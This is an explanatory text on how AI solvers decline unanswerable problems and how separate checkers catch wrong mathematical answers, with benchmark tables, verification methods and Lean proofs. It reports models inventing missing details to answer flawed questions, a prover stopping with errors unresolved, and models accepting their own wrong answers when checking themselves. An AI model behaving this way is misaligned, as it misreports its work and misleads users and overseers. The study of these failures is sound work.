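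In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that the models should not have answered. Some had no known answer, some relied on a false premise, and others lacked essential details. The researchers made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. For example, "Anna has 12 eggs and sells 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?"

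Larger models were barely better at declining than smaller ones. Two models with extra reasoning training, a DeepSeek R1 model and s1, declined such questions 24% less often on average than their counterparts without it. They often invented the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their working. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable problems but generally worse at declining. In a separate series, with a model released after each stage of training, the stage that rewarded right answers reduced abstention, as expected from the incentive to guess.

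The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, all from 2024 or early 2025. The language model that sorted the replies into answers and refusals was also right only 88% of the time on a hand-labelled sample. AbstentionBench is therefore good evidence of a problem in the first widely used reasoning models, but it doesn't measure current ones.

In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder mathematics. They asked mathematicians for original research-level problems and kept 99 rejected submissions that turned out to contain contradictions, lack necessary assumptions or have no unique answer. The flaws are realistic because the mathematicians presumably did not intend them. A model gets credit only if it recognizes that a problem is flawed, so a bare "I don't know" counts as wrong. The table compares each model's score on these problems with the share of 340 sound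 research-level problems it solved, averaged over three attempts.

| Model | Sound problems solved | Flaws identified |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

A model's skill at solving problems is a poor guide to its skill at rejecting flawed ones. GLM-5 identified the most flaws but solved fewer than a third as many sound problems as Gemini 3 Pro. More computation didn't reliably help models find flaws. When GPT-OSS-120B received more reasoning effort and a longer limit, the share of sound problems it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, while the share of flaws it found fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. That fall amounts to only five of 99 problems, so it may be chance.

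A model that called every problem flawed would score 100% on the second group, because all the problems in it are flawed. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model wrongly rejects a sound problem. A better test would pair each flawed problem with a nearly identical sound one, like the two versions of the polynomial problem. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and later ones may do better.

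### Train the refusal or filter the answers?

Developers disagree about whether a model should learn to decline. Some prefer to let it answer everything and use a separate score to decide which answers to release, because this filter can be adjusted at any time. Others argue that a model trained to decline can do better when errors are serious, because training also shapes which answers it attempts.

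The best evidence on training models to decline mathematics problems comes from Mohamadi and colleagues, who compared Reinforced Hesitation on MATH with a model trained to state a calibrated confidence next to its answer. They released the second model's answers only when its confidence reached $L/(1+L)$. Both models had extra training, so neither represents an unchanged solver. The table gives scores per 100 problems, calculated from the published rates. The last column uses the tested cut-off that scores best at each penalty.

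| Penalty | Trained refusal | Stated confidence, cut-off $L/(1+L)$ | Stated confidence, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 35.4 | 16.7 | 22.9 |

Trained refusal scores higher than filtering by confidence at every penalty, and much higher when the penalty is 10. Part of that large gap comes from the choice of cut-off. At a penalty of 10, the formula sets the cut-off at a confidence of 0.91, and the filtered model then answers only 45% of the problems. A cut-off of 0.83 would have raised its score from 16.7 to 22.9. A designer would have to find that cut-off on separate problems, but the difference shows how much poor calibration near the cut-off can lower a filtered model's score.

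Methods given equal penalties can still differ in coverage, the share of questions they answer. This makes it hard to tell whether a method declines the right questions or simply declines more of them. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore compares methods at matched coverage, setting the filter to answer the same share of questions as a model trained to decline. The comparison used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three collections of factual questions, but no mathematics.

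At a fixed coverage $c$, a method can lower selective risk by answering better or by choosing better what to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

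Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a filter declines 300, of which 255 would have been wrong. Then $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.85 and 145 errors remain among 700 answers, a risk of 20.7%. If training also corrects a net 35 of the remaining answers, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.05 and the risk falls to 15.7%, though this further drop does not come from declining.

They found this pattern in TruthRL, a training method with the same rewards as Reinforced Hesitation at $L=1$. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained model declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. A filter on the original model reached 84.6% using semantic entropy, which measures how widely several sampled answers vary in meaning. TruthRL had the lower risk because it answered better, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1%.

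Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only for accuracy and, after training, filtered their answers with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. The table gives the average selective risk at each trained method's coverage.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Unchanged model, semantic entropy | Unchanged model, probe | Accuracy training, then probe |
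|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Filtering an unchanged model's answers beat two of the three trained methods, but TruthRL beat filtering by more than four percentage points. Accuracy training followed by a probe did better than all three on average, though its lead over TruthRL was small. Across three versions of TruthRL, it had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That lead came from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.1 points. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models.

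The filter has a clearer advantage in controlling coverage, because moving its cut-off can produce any coverage. In contrast, when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for declining, equivalent to penalties of about 0.33, 1 and 3, its coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Mohamadi and colleagues' results on MATH are consistent with this: raising the penalty from 1 to 5 reduced coverage by only 7 points.

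Terven and colleagues, also in October 2026, reported the strongest result for leaving the solver unchanged. They compared methods by a fixed score, the earlier scoring rule divided by $1+L$. A right answer earns $1-\tau$, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-\tau$, where $\tau = L/(1+L)$ is the minimum confidence that justifies an answer. They tested Qwen3-14B at $\tau = 0.65$ and $\tau = 0.85$ on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

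One filter had the model reassess its own answer, with the resulting score recalibrated on 500 questions. Another used a selector, a separately trained version of the model that learned from 8,000 labelled answers to predict which were right. The table compares both with the best of four reinforcement-learning variants, averaged over the two values of $\tau$.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score per 1,000 | NQ-Open score per 1,000 |
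|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 24.2 | −30.8 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 42.5 | −12.0 |
| Best trained refusal | 27.6% | 22.1% | 9.1 | −22.5 |
| Declining everything | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors. This advantage was similar in all three training runs and remained after a partial human review, which found that the automatic grader had marked 40 right answers as wrong in a sample of 150 responses.

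The results for models trained to decline varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell whether any of their changes to the reward helped. They also trained each of these models on only 504 questions, while the selector had answers to 2,000. Their experiment therefore shows that a selector can be a good use of limited resources, but it doesn't show that training a model to decline fails.

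On NQ-Open, none of these methods did better than declining every question. Terven and colleagues calibrated the filters on TriviaQA and didn't adjust them for NQ-Open. At $\tau = 0.85$, the selector released answers to only 4.3% of the NQ-Open questions, and 33.8% of those answers were wrong, more than twice the 15% the cut-off was meant to allow.

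## How can a separate check catch a confident wrong answer?

Many mathematical answers can be tested quickly, unlike answers to factual questions such as those in NQ-Open, for which the filters in the previous section had to rely on a model's own scores. A checker, a procedure separate from the solver, can apply the test and accept the answer, reject it or leave it undecided. The checker examines the answer itself, so a high confidence score doesn't help a wrong answer pass.

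When Welleck and colleagues gave Lample and Charton's neural integrator the function $17\cos(83x)$, it returned $\tfrac{1}{17}\sin(83x)$. The correct integral is $\tfrac{17}{83}\sin(83x)$. The wrong answer looks plausible, because it has the right function and reuses a number from the problem. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\frac{1}{17}\sin(83x) = \frac{83}{17}\cos(83x).$$

At $x=0$ this equals $83/17$, or about 4.88, while the integrand equals 17. That one comparison proves that the answer is wrong.

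### Differentiation and substitution

Checking an integral is easier than finding it because differentiation has a rule for every operation in a formula, and a program can apply the rules in one pass. Integration has no general rule for a product or for one function inside another, so the solver has to search for a formula. Davis describes this as a search through an enormous space for something that usually doesn't exist. Factoring is also harder to do than to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial takes 23 divisions by primes, but one multiplication confirms that $83 \times 97 = 8{,}051$.

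To check a proposed integral $F$ of $f$, a program differentiates $F$ and then decides whether $F' - f$ is zero. If the program correctly simplifies the difference to zero, $F$ is an integral of $f$ wherever both formulas have values. Passing this check doesn't justify using $F$ across a point where either formula has no value. For example, $\log|x|$ passes the check for $1/x$ but can't be used to find the area under $1/x$ from $-1$ to $1$, because neither formula has a value at $0$. A rejection shows only that this $F$ is wrong, and another formula may still be right.

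For a differential equation, the checker substitutes the proposed solution into the equation. It must also test the starting value, because an equation usually has many solutions. Knapp and Wagon, in *Mathematica in Action*, use the equation $x' = 2x + \cos t$ with $x(0) = -2/5$. Every function of the form

$$x(t) = \frac{\sin t - 2\cos t}{5} + C e^{2t}$$

satisfies the equation, but only $C = 0$ gives the right starting value.

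This equation also shows why numerical answers are harder to check. Mathematica's numerical solver produced a plausible but badly wrong curve up to $t = 7.5$. A curve can satisfy the equation exactly, start very close to the right value, and still end up far from the true solution. A starting value off by one millionth gives $C = 10^{-6}$, and by $t = 7.5$ the extra term has grown to $10^{-6} \times e^{15}$, or about 3.3, while the true solution never exceeds 0.45 in size.

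When no formula is available, Knapp and Wagon suggest changing the starting value slightly and solving again. For a forced pendulum equation, a change of one millionth moved the computed value at $t=100$ from $-0.43$ to $-1.48$, so neither value could be trusted. But passing this test doesn't show that a solution is correct. The test missed a bad solution to another equation because that equation's nearby solutions converge, which erases the change.

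### Random points and random vectors

Sometimes a few evaluations can replace the simplifier. Suppose the difference $D$ between two expressions is a polynomial of degree $d$ that isn't zero everywhere. In one variable, $D$ has at most $d$ roots, so a random point rarely hits one. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. If a program draws each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set $S$ of numbers, then

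$$P(D = 0 \text{ at the chosen point}) \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

For a polynomial of degree 20 and a set of a million numbers, the bound is 0.00002. A second independent point lowers it to $4 \times 10^{-10}$. The checker can therefore still accept a wrong answer, but only with at most this small probability, which comes from its random choices. The bound holds for every wrong answer, however the solver produced it, provided the program uses exact arithmetic.

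Functions like sine and cosine have no degree, so the lemma doesn't cover them. The function $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at every whole number, so a checker that tested only whole numbers would mistake it for the zero function. Testing at random decimals avoids this mistake, but a computer can't distinguish zero from a difference of $10^{-40}$ unless it uses enough digits. Evaluation still catches most gross errors with little computation. The wrong integral of $17\cos(83x)$ passes only at points where $\cos(83x)$ is zero or very close to it.

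The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a similar test for matrices. The direct way to check whether $AB = C$ for $n \times n$ matrices is to multiply $A$ by $B$, which takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Freivalds' test picks a vector $r$ whose entries are randomly 0 or 1 and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes about $3n^2$ multiplications.

If $AB \ne C$, the matrix $AB - C$ has a nonzero entry, say in row $i$ and column $j$. If the other entries of $r$ stay fixed, switching $r_j$ between 0 and 1 changes the result for row $i$, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. For $n = 1{,}000$, those 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

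The proposed inverse $P$ from the earlier section on confidence scores shows the worst case. The product $PM$ has a 2 in the top left corner, where the identity matrix has a 1. Any vector that starts with 1 reveals this error, while any vector that starts with 0 misses it. The guarantee applies to exact arithmetic. If a learned solver returns decimals, the check needs a tolerance for rounding and will miss errors smaller than that tolerance.

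### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic handles rounding by replacing each number with a range that is certain to contain it. After every operation, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. If the program is correct, the final range contains the true value.

An earlier example computed the area under $e^{x^2}$ between 1 and 2 with the wrong formula $e^{x^2}/(2x)$, which gave 12.29. The function $e^{x^2}$ rises throughout this interval, so on any piece of it the function lies between its values at the two ends. If we split the interval into equal pieces and use these values as the heights of rectangles, the total area of the shorter rectangles is a lower limit on the true area, and the total area of the taller ones is an upper limit.

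| Pieces | Area is at least | Area is at most | Verdict on 12.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.10 | 32.04 | Undecided |
| 10 | 12.57 | 17.76 | Rejected |

The limits are too wide to be conclusive with two pieces, but ten pieces are enough to prove the answer wrong. With enough pieces, the same method can also prove that a correct answer lies within a chosen tolerance of the true value.

Interval arithmetic can prove that two formulas differ, but not that they are equal. If the range for $F' - f$ at some point excludes zero, the formulas differ. If the range includes zero, however narrow it is, they may be equal or merely close.

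### Answers that carry a certificate

A solver can make checking easier by returning extra information with its answer, called a certificate. Suppose a solver claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but they don't show that no larger number does. The solver can add the equation

$$7 \times 462 - 3 \times 1{,}071 = 21.$$

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must divide the left side, so it must also divide 21 and can't be larger. If the checker accepts the answer, it has now proved the whole claim, that 21 is the greatest common divisor. Computer scientists call a method that always supplies such evidence a certifying algorithm. Its user only has to trust the program that checks the evidence, which is much simpler than the one that found the answer.

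Certificates are especially useful for negative answers. Differentiation can confirm a proposed integral, but it can't confirm a report that no elementary integral exists. For $e^{x^2}$, a solver could return the condition $R' + 2xR = 1$ from Liouville's theorem, with a short argument that no ratio of polynomials $R$ satisfies it, so that a checker could verify the refusal.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan showed in 1989 that a checker can sometimes work without a certificate by running the solver on other inputs. Under their definition, a program checker must, with high probability, accept the answer if the solver is correct on every input and report a fault if the solver's answer to the current problem is wrong.

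Suppose a program claims that two networks of points joined by lines, $G$ and $H$, differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points of $G$ produces $H$. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result is the same as $G$. If the networks differ, a correct program's reply always matches the coin flip. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about the flip, so the reply matches it only half the time. A false claim therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. Passing supports only this one answer, and the program may still be wrong about other networks.

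A similar consistency test would have caught the neural integrator's failure on $x^{209} + x^{764}$, because its answers for the two terms contradict its answer for the sum. But for integration, passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct, because a solver's errors can be consistent with each other.

### When the checker can't decide

All the checks on formulas eventually require deciding whether some expression is zero. Davis cites Daniel Richardson's theorem from the late 1960s that no program can decide this for every expression in a broad class. The class includes expressions built from a variable, rational numbers and $\pi$ using arithmetic, exponentials, sines and absolute values.

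The theorem rests on the fact that $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero exactly at the whole numbers. This makes it possible, roughly speaking, to write a function $h$ that drops below 1 somewhere if a given equation has a solution in whole numbers, and otherwise never does. The expression

$$|h - 1| - (h - 1)$$

is then zero everywhere if the equation has no solution, and positive somewhere if it has one. A program that could always recognize zero could therefore tell which equations have whole-number solutions, and mathematicians have proved that no program can do this for all equations.

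A program can eventually prove that two continuous formulas differ by trying more and more points, with more and more digits, until interval arithmetic shows a difference at one of them. If the formulas are equal, this search never ends, and the program needs a simplification or proof that it may not find. Davis adds that the zero test, which checks whether the difference between two formulas is zero, is often fairly straightforward in practice, and for polynomials a program can always settle it by expanding. For formulas with no such guaranteed method, a checker with a time limit needs "undecided" as a third verdict.

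How people count answers that a checker leaves undecided can change their results. Suppose a checker accepts 70 of 100 answers, rejects 10 and runs out of time on 20. The failure rate is 10% if the undecided answers count as right and 30% if they count as wrong.

Welleck and colleagues mostly counted time-outs as correct, a rule they called generous. They also wrote that an answer nobody can feasibly verify is incorrect for practical purposes, which would justify counting time-outs as incorrect. They reduced the number of undecided cases by discarding problems with hyperbolic functions, which SymPy simplified poorly. In preliminary tests, simplifying the derivative and the integrand separately before subtracting them also tended to reduce time-outs.

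The generous rule becomes more generous as the list of candidates grows, because a single time-out can turn a failure into a success. If each candidate had an independent 2% chance of timing out, at least one of 50 would do so on 64% of problems. When Welleck and colleagues tested sums of solved validation problems with 50 candidates, they found abnormally many time-outs, and for that test alone they stopped counting time-outs as correct. The 6.8% failure rate reported earlier for sums of two therefore follows a stricter rule than the 14.5% for ten candidates, so the real improvement was probably larger than these figures suggest.

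### What checking costs

Checking also takes time, which grows with the number of candidates. Welleck and colleagues measured this on 3,000 sums of powers of $x$, 1,000 each with two, three and four terms. The neural integrator could integrate every term separately. The table gives the percentage of sums it failed to integrate.

| Candidates per problem | Two terms | Three terms | Four terms | Checking time for all 3,000 |
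|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.9 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 72.4 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 28 minutes |
| 50 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 86.2 | 2 hours 15 minutes |

Checking up to 50 candidates per problem instead of one took about 25 times as long and raised the number of solved problems from 158 to 517. The measured times are lower bounds, because the program stopped at the first accepted candidate and gave SymPy at most one second to check each one. If the program had checked all 50 candidates for every problem and each check had used its full second, the run would have taken almost 42 hours.

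Even after that effort, the integrator failed on more than 80% of the sums. Some of the apparent gains may also come from time-outs, which count as solved. With 50 candidates, the integrator did better on sums of four terms than on sums of three, although the longer sums are harder. This may be because longer expressions are more likely to time out.

Extra candidates helped far more on single cosines like $17\cos(83x)$. The top answer was wrong on 28.2% of these, but only 0.1% had no correct answer among 500 candidates. A checker can only find an answer that the solver has proposed, so extra candidates help only if they differ from those already in the list. When Welleck and colleagues replaced beam search with random sampling on exponential problems, 500 samples contained only 14 distinct answers.

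A designer can save much of the time by first evaluating each candidate at a few points. This takes a tiny fraction of a second and removes badly wrong answers, such as one that gives 4.88 instead of 17, so the slow simplifier only has to examine the rest.

### How much an accepted answer gains

An accepted answer can still be wrong unless the check proves it right. The probability that it is right depends on three numbers: the share $p$ of the solver's answers that are right, the share $u$ of right answers that the checker accepts, and the share $v$ of wrong answers that it accepts (the false acceptance rate).

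Out of $N$ answers, the checker accepts $pNu$ right ones and $(1-p)Nv$ wrong ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{u}{v}.$$

When the checker accepts an answer, the prior odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by $u/v$. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives the same formula and shows that acceptance by a perfect checker, with $v = 0$, proves the answer correct, while acceptance by a checker with $u = v$ leaves the odds unchanged.

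Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 285 of the 300 right ones and 35 of the 700 wrong ones. An accepted answer is right with probability $285/320$, or about 89%. The table repeats the calculation for other solvers, and for a stricter checker that accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers.

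| Right before the check | Right if accepted, $v = 5\%$ | Right if accepted, $v = 0.1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 5% | 50% | 98% |
| 30% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

A checker that works well on routine problems can be inadequate on hard ones, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver is right only 5% of the time, about half the answers that pass the check are wrong.

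Chow's rule has a cut-off probability of $L/(1+L)$, which is the same as odds of $L$, so the solver should give an answer only if the formula puts its odds after the check above $L$. For the solver that is right 30% of the time, the odds after acceptance are $\tfrac{3}{7} \times 19$, or about 8.1. That is enough for $L=1$ but not for $L=9$, where the 320 accepted answers would score $285 - 9 \times 35 = -30$. A second check with the same rates would raise the odds to about 155 if its errors were independent of the first check's.

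The same calculation can help decide whether to release undecided answers. Suppose that a checker leaves 20% of right answers undecided but only 2% of wrong ones, because numerical evaluation exposes most wrong answers. The odds that an undecided answer is right are then $\tfrac{3}{7} \times \tfrac{20}{2}$, or about 4.3, a probability of about 81%. Releasing it makes sense for $L=1$ but not for $L=9$.

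Letting the solver retry after a rejection can make accepted answers less reliable. Aksu analyses a system that generates answers until the checker accepts one, and abstains after a set number of rejections. If every problem is equally hard, allowing five attempts raises coverage from 32% to 85%, and accepted answers are still right 89% of the time. But real problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the solver is always right on 300 problems and always wrong on another 700, and the checker's errors are independent across attempts. After up to five attempts, the checker has accepted a right answer to practically all of the 300 and a wrong answer to about 158 of the 700, so only 65% of accepted answers are right.

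Aksu assumes that the checker's errors don't depend on the solver's once one knows whether the answer is right. If the solver tends to make the mistakes that the checker misses, the real value of $v$ is higher than the value measured on other wrong answers.

### Language models with a computer algebra system

A computer algebra system can test answers proposed by a language model. In *Generate, Verify, Refine*, a conference talk, Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026) had language models propose solutions to about 1,500 difficult integrals from benchmarks, books and the MIT Integration Bee. Their system accepted an answer only if it passed derivative and numerical checks.

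For $\int x^7\cos(x^4)\,dx$, the model first proposed $\tfrac14 x^4\sin(x^4)$. The derivative of that answer is $x^7\cos(x^4) + x^3\sin(x^4)$, which doesn't match the integrand because of the extra second term, so the answer failed the check. The system reported the failure to the model, and the new answer included the missing $\tfrac14\cos(x^4)$ and passed.

A definite integral needs a different check, because its answer is a number and differentiation can't test it. For $\int_0^1 x^2\log(1+x)\,dx$, the proposed answer was $\tfrac13\log 2 - \tfrac59$, or about $-0.325$. The integrand is never negative on this interval, so a negative answer must be wrong. The correct value is $\tfrac23\log 2 - \tfrac{5}{18}$, or about 0.184.

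The models could also rewrite a problem, and the computer algebra system then tested whether the new version equalled the old one. In one case, both the algebra system and the language model had failed on $\int x^3\log^3(x+2)\log(x+3)\,dx$. The model suggested replacing $x^3$ with

$$(x+2)^3 - 6(x+2)^2 + 12(x+2) - 8,$$

which is easy to verify because both sides are polynomials. It then solved the rewritten integral. Belyy and colleagues report that feedback and rewriting added verified solutions even for the strongest models, and that rewriting helped weaker ones more.

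Most of the cost comes from generating answers. One attempt at each of 100 integrals cost about \$56 with GPT-5.5 Pro and \$1.74 with DeepSeek V4. With feedback and rewriting, the DeepSeek V4 total was \$10.79. The slides list \$169.80 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but that seems to count its first attempt twice. Adding its stages the same way as for DeepSeek gives about \$113.

Physics problems are harder to check because their answers often have no simple test, so a checker has to examine the working. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, built a checker in which a language model splits a solution into steps and writes SymPy code to test them. A typical solution had about eight steps, and the checker ran code on 83% of them. In one problem, it found an average that was wrong by a factor of the standard deviation.

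The study drew 50 solutions per problem from Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared ways of choosing one. The problems came from the two hardest levels of TPBench, a collection of theoretical physics problems, and from the later questions of the AIME.

| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) | AIME (20 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% | 71.6% |
| Model judges the solutions | 71.4% | 27.3% | 60% |
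| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% | 80% |
| SymPy-aided checker | 71.4% | 54.5% | 80% |
| At least one of 50 correct | 85.7% | 63.6% | 100% |

On the hardest physics problems, the SymPy-aided checker found six of the seven correct answers available, while choosing the most common answer found four. On Level 4, the checker got one fewer problem right than choosing the most common answer, and on the AIME it did no better. The results suggest that symbolic checks help most with long calculations, but the samples are too small to say by how much.

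None of these methods could decline to answer. On four of the 11 hardest problems, all 50 solutions were wrong, so even a perfect checker that had to choose one would have given a wrong answer.

The checker could also verify only some kinds of mathematics. It handled polynomial algebra, ordinary derivatives and integrals, and some approximations and limits, but not general calculations with tensors, which general relativity uses, or the advanced path integrals of quantum field theory. Gao and colleagues found that it sometimes penalized correct steps because it couldn't verify them. This in effect treats undecided steps as wrong, which lowers the share of right answers the checker accepts. Acceptance also proves less than it does for an integral, because a language model chose which steps to test and wrote the code.

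### Formal proofs

When the task is to prove a theorem, the answer is an argument rather than a formula, so differentiation or substitution can't test it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Checking such proofs may take a lot of work when they are written in ordinary prose.

A formal proof turns the argument into a certificate. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the allowed rules. The proof can come from an unreliable source, such as a language model, because the kernel checks it anyway. If the kernel is correct and the axioms are sound, acceptance proves the theorem as written in Lean, though that may not match what the author meant.

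Formal proof can also settle some cases that a simplifier leaves undecided. The simplifier has to find a way to show that two expressions are equal, while the kernel only has to check the steps that the solver supplies.

Lean lets users mark gaps in a proof with the word "sorry". A file with such a gap compiles with only a warning, so a checker that looked only for errors would accept an unfinished proof. In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) therefore count a proof as complete only if it compiles without errors and contains no "sorry" or equivalent. They assign this check to a separate component because the language model that writes the proofs sometimes stops while errors remain.

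Writing out every step can also expose mistakes in human work. When a cryptography researcher used Ax-Prover to formalize a result about matrices, the process revealed a subtle gap in the informal argument. The finished proof took two days on a laptop.

In August 2026, OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the published files contained no "sorry", the keyword that declares a gap in a Lean proof.

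OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs, but not all, came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half the results had appeared without full verification.

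OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. That figure counts only the problems found in the first days, so it is a poor guide to the final error rate.

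Formalizing everything first would have delayed the release and cost more. OpenAI said that the model took 88 hours to develop the argument for its proposed solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and that formalization and verification took another 17. If other results need a similar share, checking adds about a fifth to the time, which seems a modest delay for catching an error before other papers depend on it. Until a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a reader can treat its result as undecided.

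## When does the check itself let a wrong answer through?

The odds formula in the previous section depends on the checker's false acceptance rate. A designer can measure this rate on a sample of wrong answers, but it may be higher on the answers the system produces later. A wrong answer can pass because the checker repeats the solver's mistake, tests a different question from the one the user asked, tolerates an error that turns out to matter, or relies on a faulty tool.

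### Two checks that fail on the same answers

Suppose each of two checkers accepts 10% of wrong answers, and the system releases an answer only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 1% of wrong answers pass both. If they fail on exactly the same answers, the second checker adds nothing and 10% still pass. In general, if each accepts a share $v$ of wrong answers and $\rho$ is the correlation between their verdicts on those answers,

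$$P(\text{both accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = v^2 + \rho\, v(1-v).$$

The table applies this to a solver that is right 30% of the time, with checkers that accept every right answer.

| Correlation | Wrong answers that pass both | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 81.1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of wrong answers that get through. Adding checkers helps less than one might expect, because all of them may miss some of the same mistakes. If every checker misses the same 2% of wrong answers, at least that many will pass no matter how many checkers the designer adds.

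People who work separately also make overlapping mistakes. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write versions of one program from the same specification, then ran all the versions on a million test cases. According to *Spec, Code, Tests, One Author* (2026), about half of the 45 faults they found were correlated across versions. In 1,255 cases, several versions failed at once, sometimes as many as eight.

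Two checkers can accept the same wrong answers more often than independence would predict, even if their authors had no contact, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all wrong answers are subtle, and each checker accepts 20% of those and none of the rest. Each checker then accepts 10% of all wrong answers. If the checkers err independently on the subtle ones, both accept 4% of those, or 2% of all wrong answers, which is twice the 1% expected if they erred independently overall. A designer can measure the overlap by running both checkers on answers known to be wrong. With 300 such answers, each checker would accept about 30, and both would accept about 3 if their errors were independent.

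### Checks written by the solver

A language model that writes both a solution and the code to check it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, so a model might add them and answer 41. The right answer is 33, because the 8 multiples of 12 were counted twice. If the code only checks that the answer equals $25 + 16$, the wrong answer passes. Code that tested each number from 1 to 100, without relying on the solution, would have found the error.

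In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang measured how often checks accept wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. When one model wrote both the solution and the checks, the false acceptance rate was 13.8%. It rose with difficulty, from 1.4% at the easiest of five levels to 30.8% at the hardest.

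Researchers use "false acceptance rate" to mean either the share of wrong answers that pass the check (the meaning used here) or the share of passing answers that are wrong. The published figures are compatible with both meanings, but the second share rises whenever the solver gets less accurate, even if the checker is no worse. For example, if a checker accepted every right answer and 30% of wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy fell from 95% to 40%, the second share would rise from 1.6% to 31%, which is almost exactly the published range.

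Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the first meaning, and their results show more directly that models are lenient towards their own mistakes. They had 21 language models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family and answers from other families, on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

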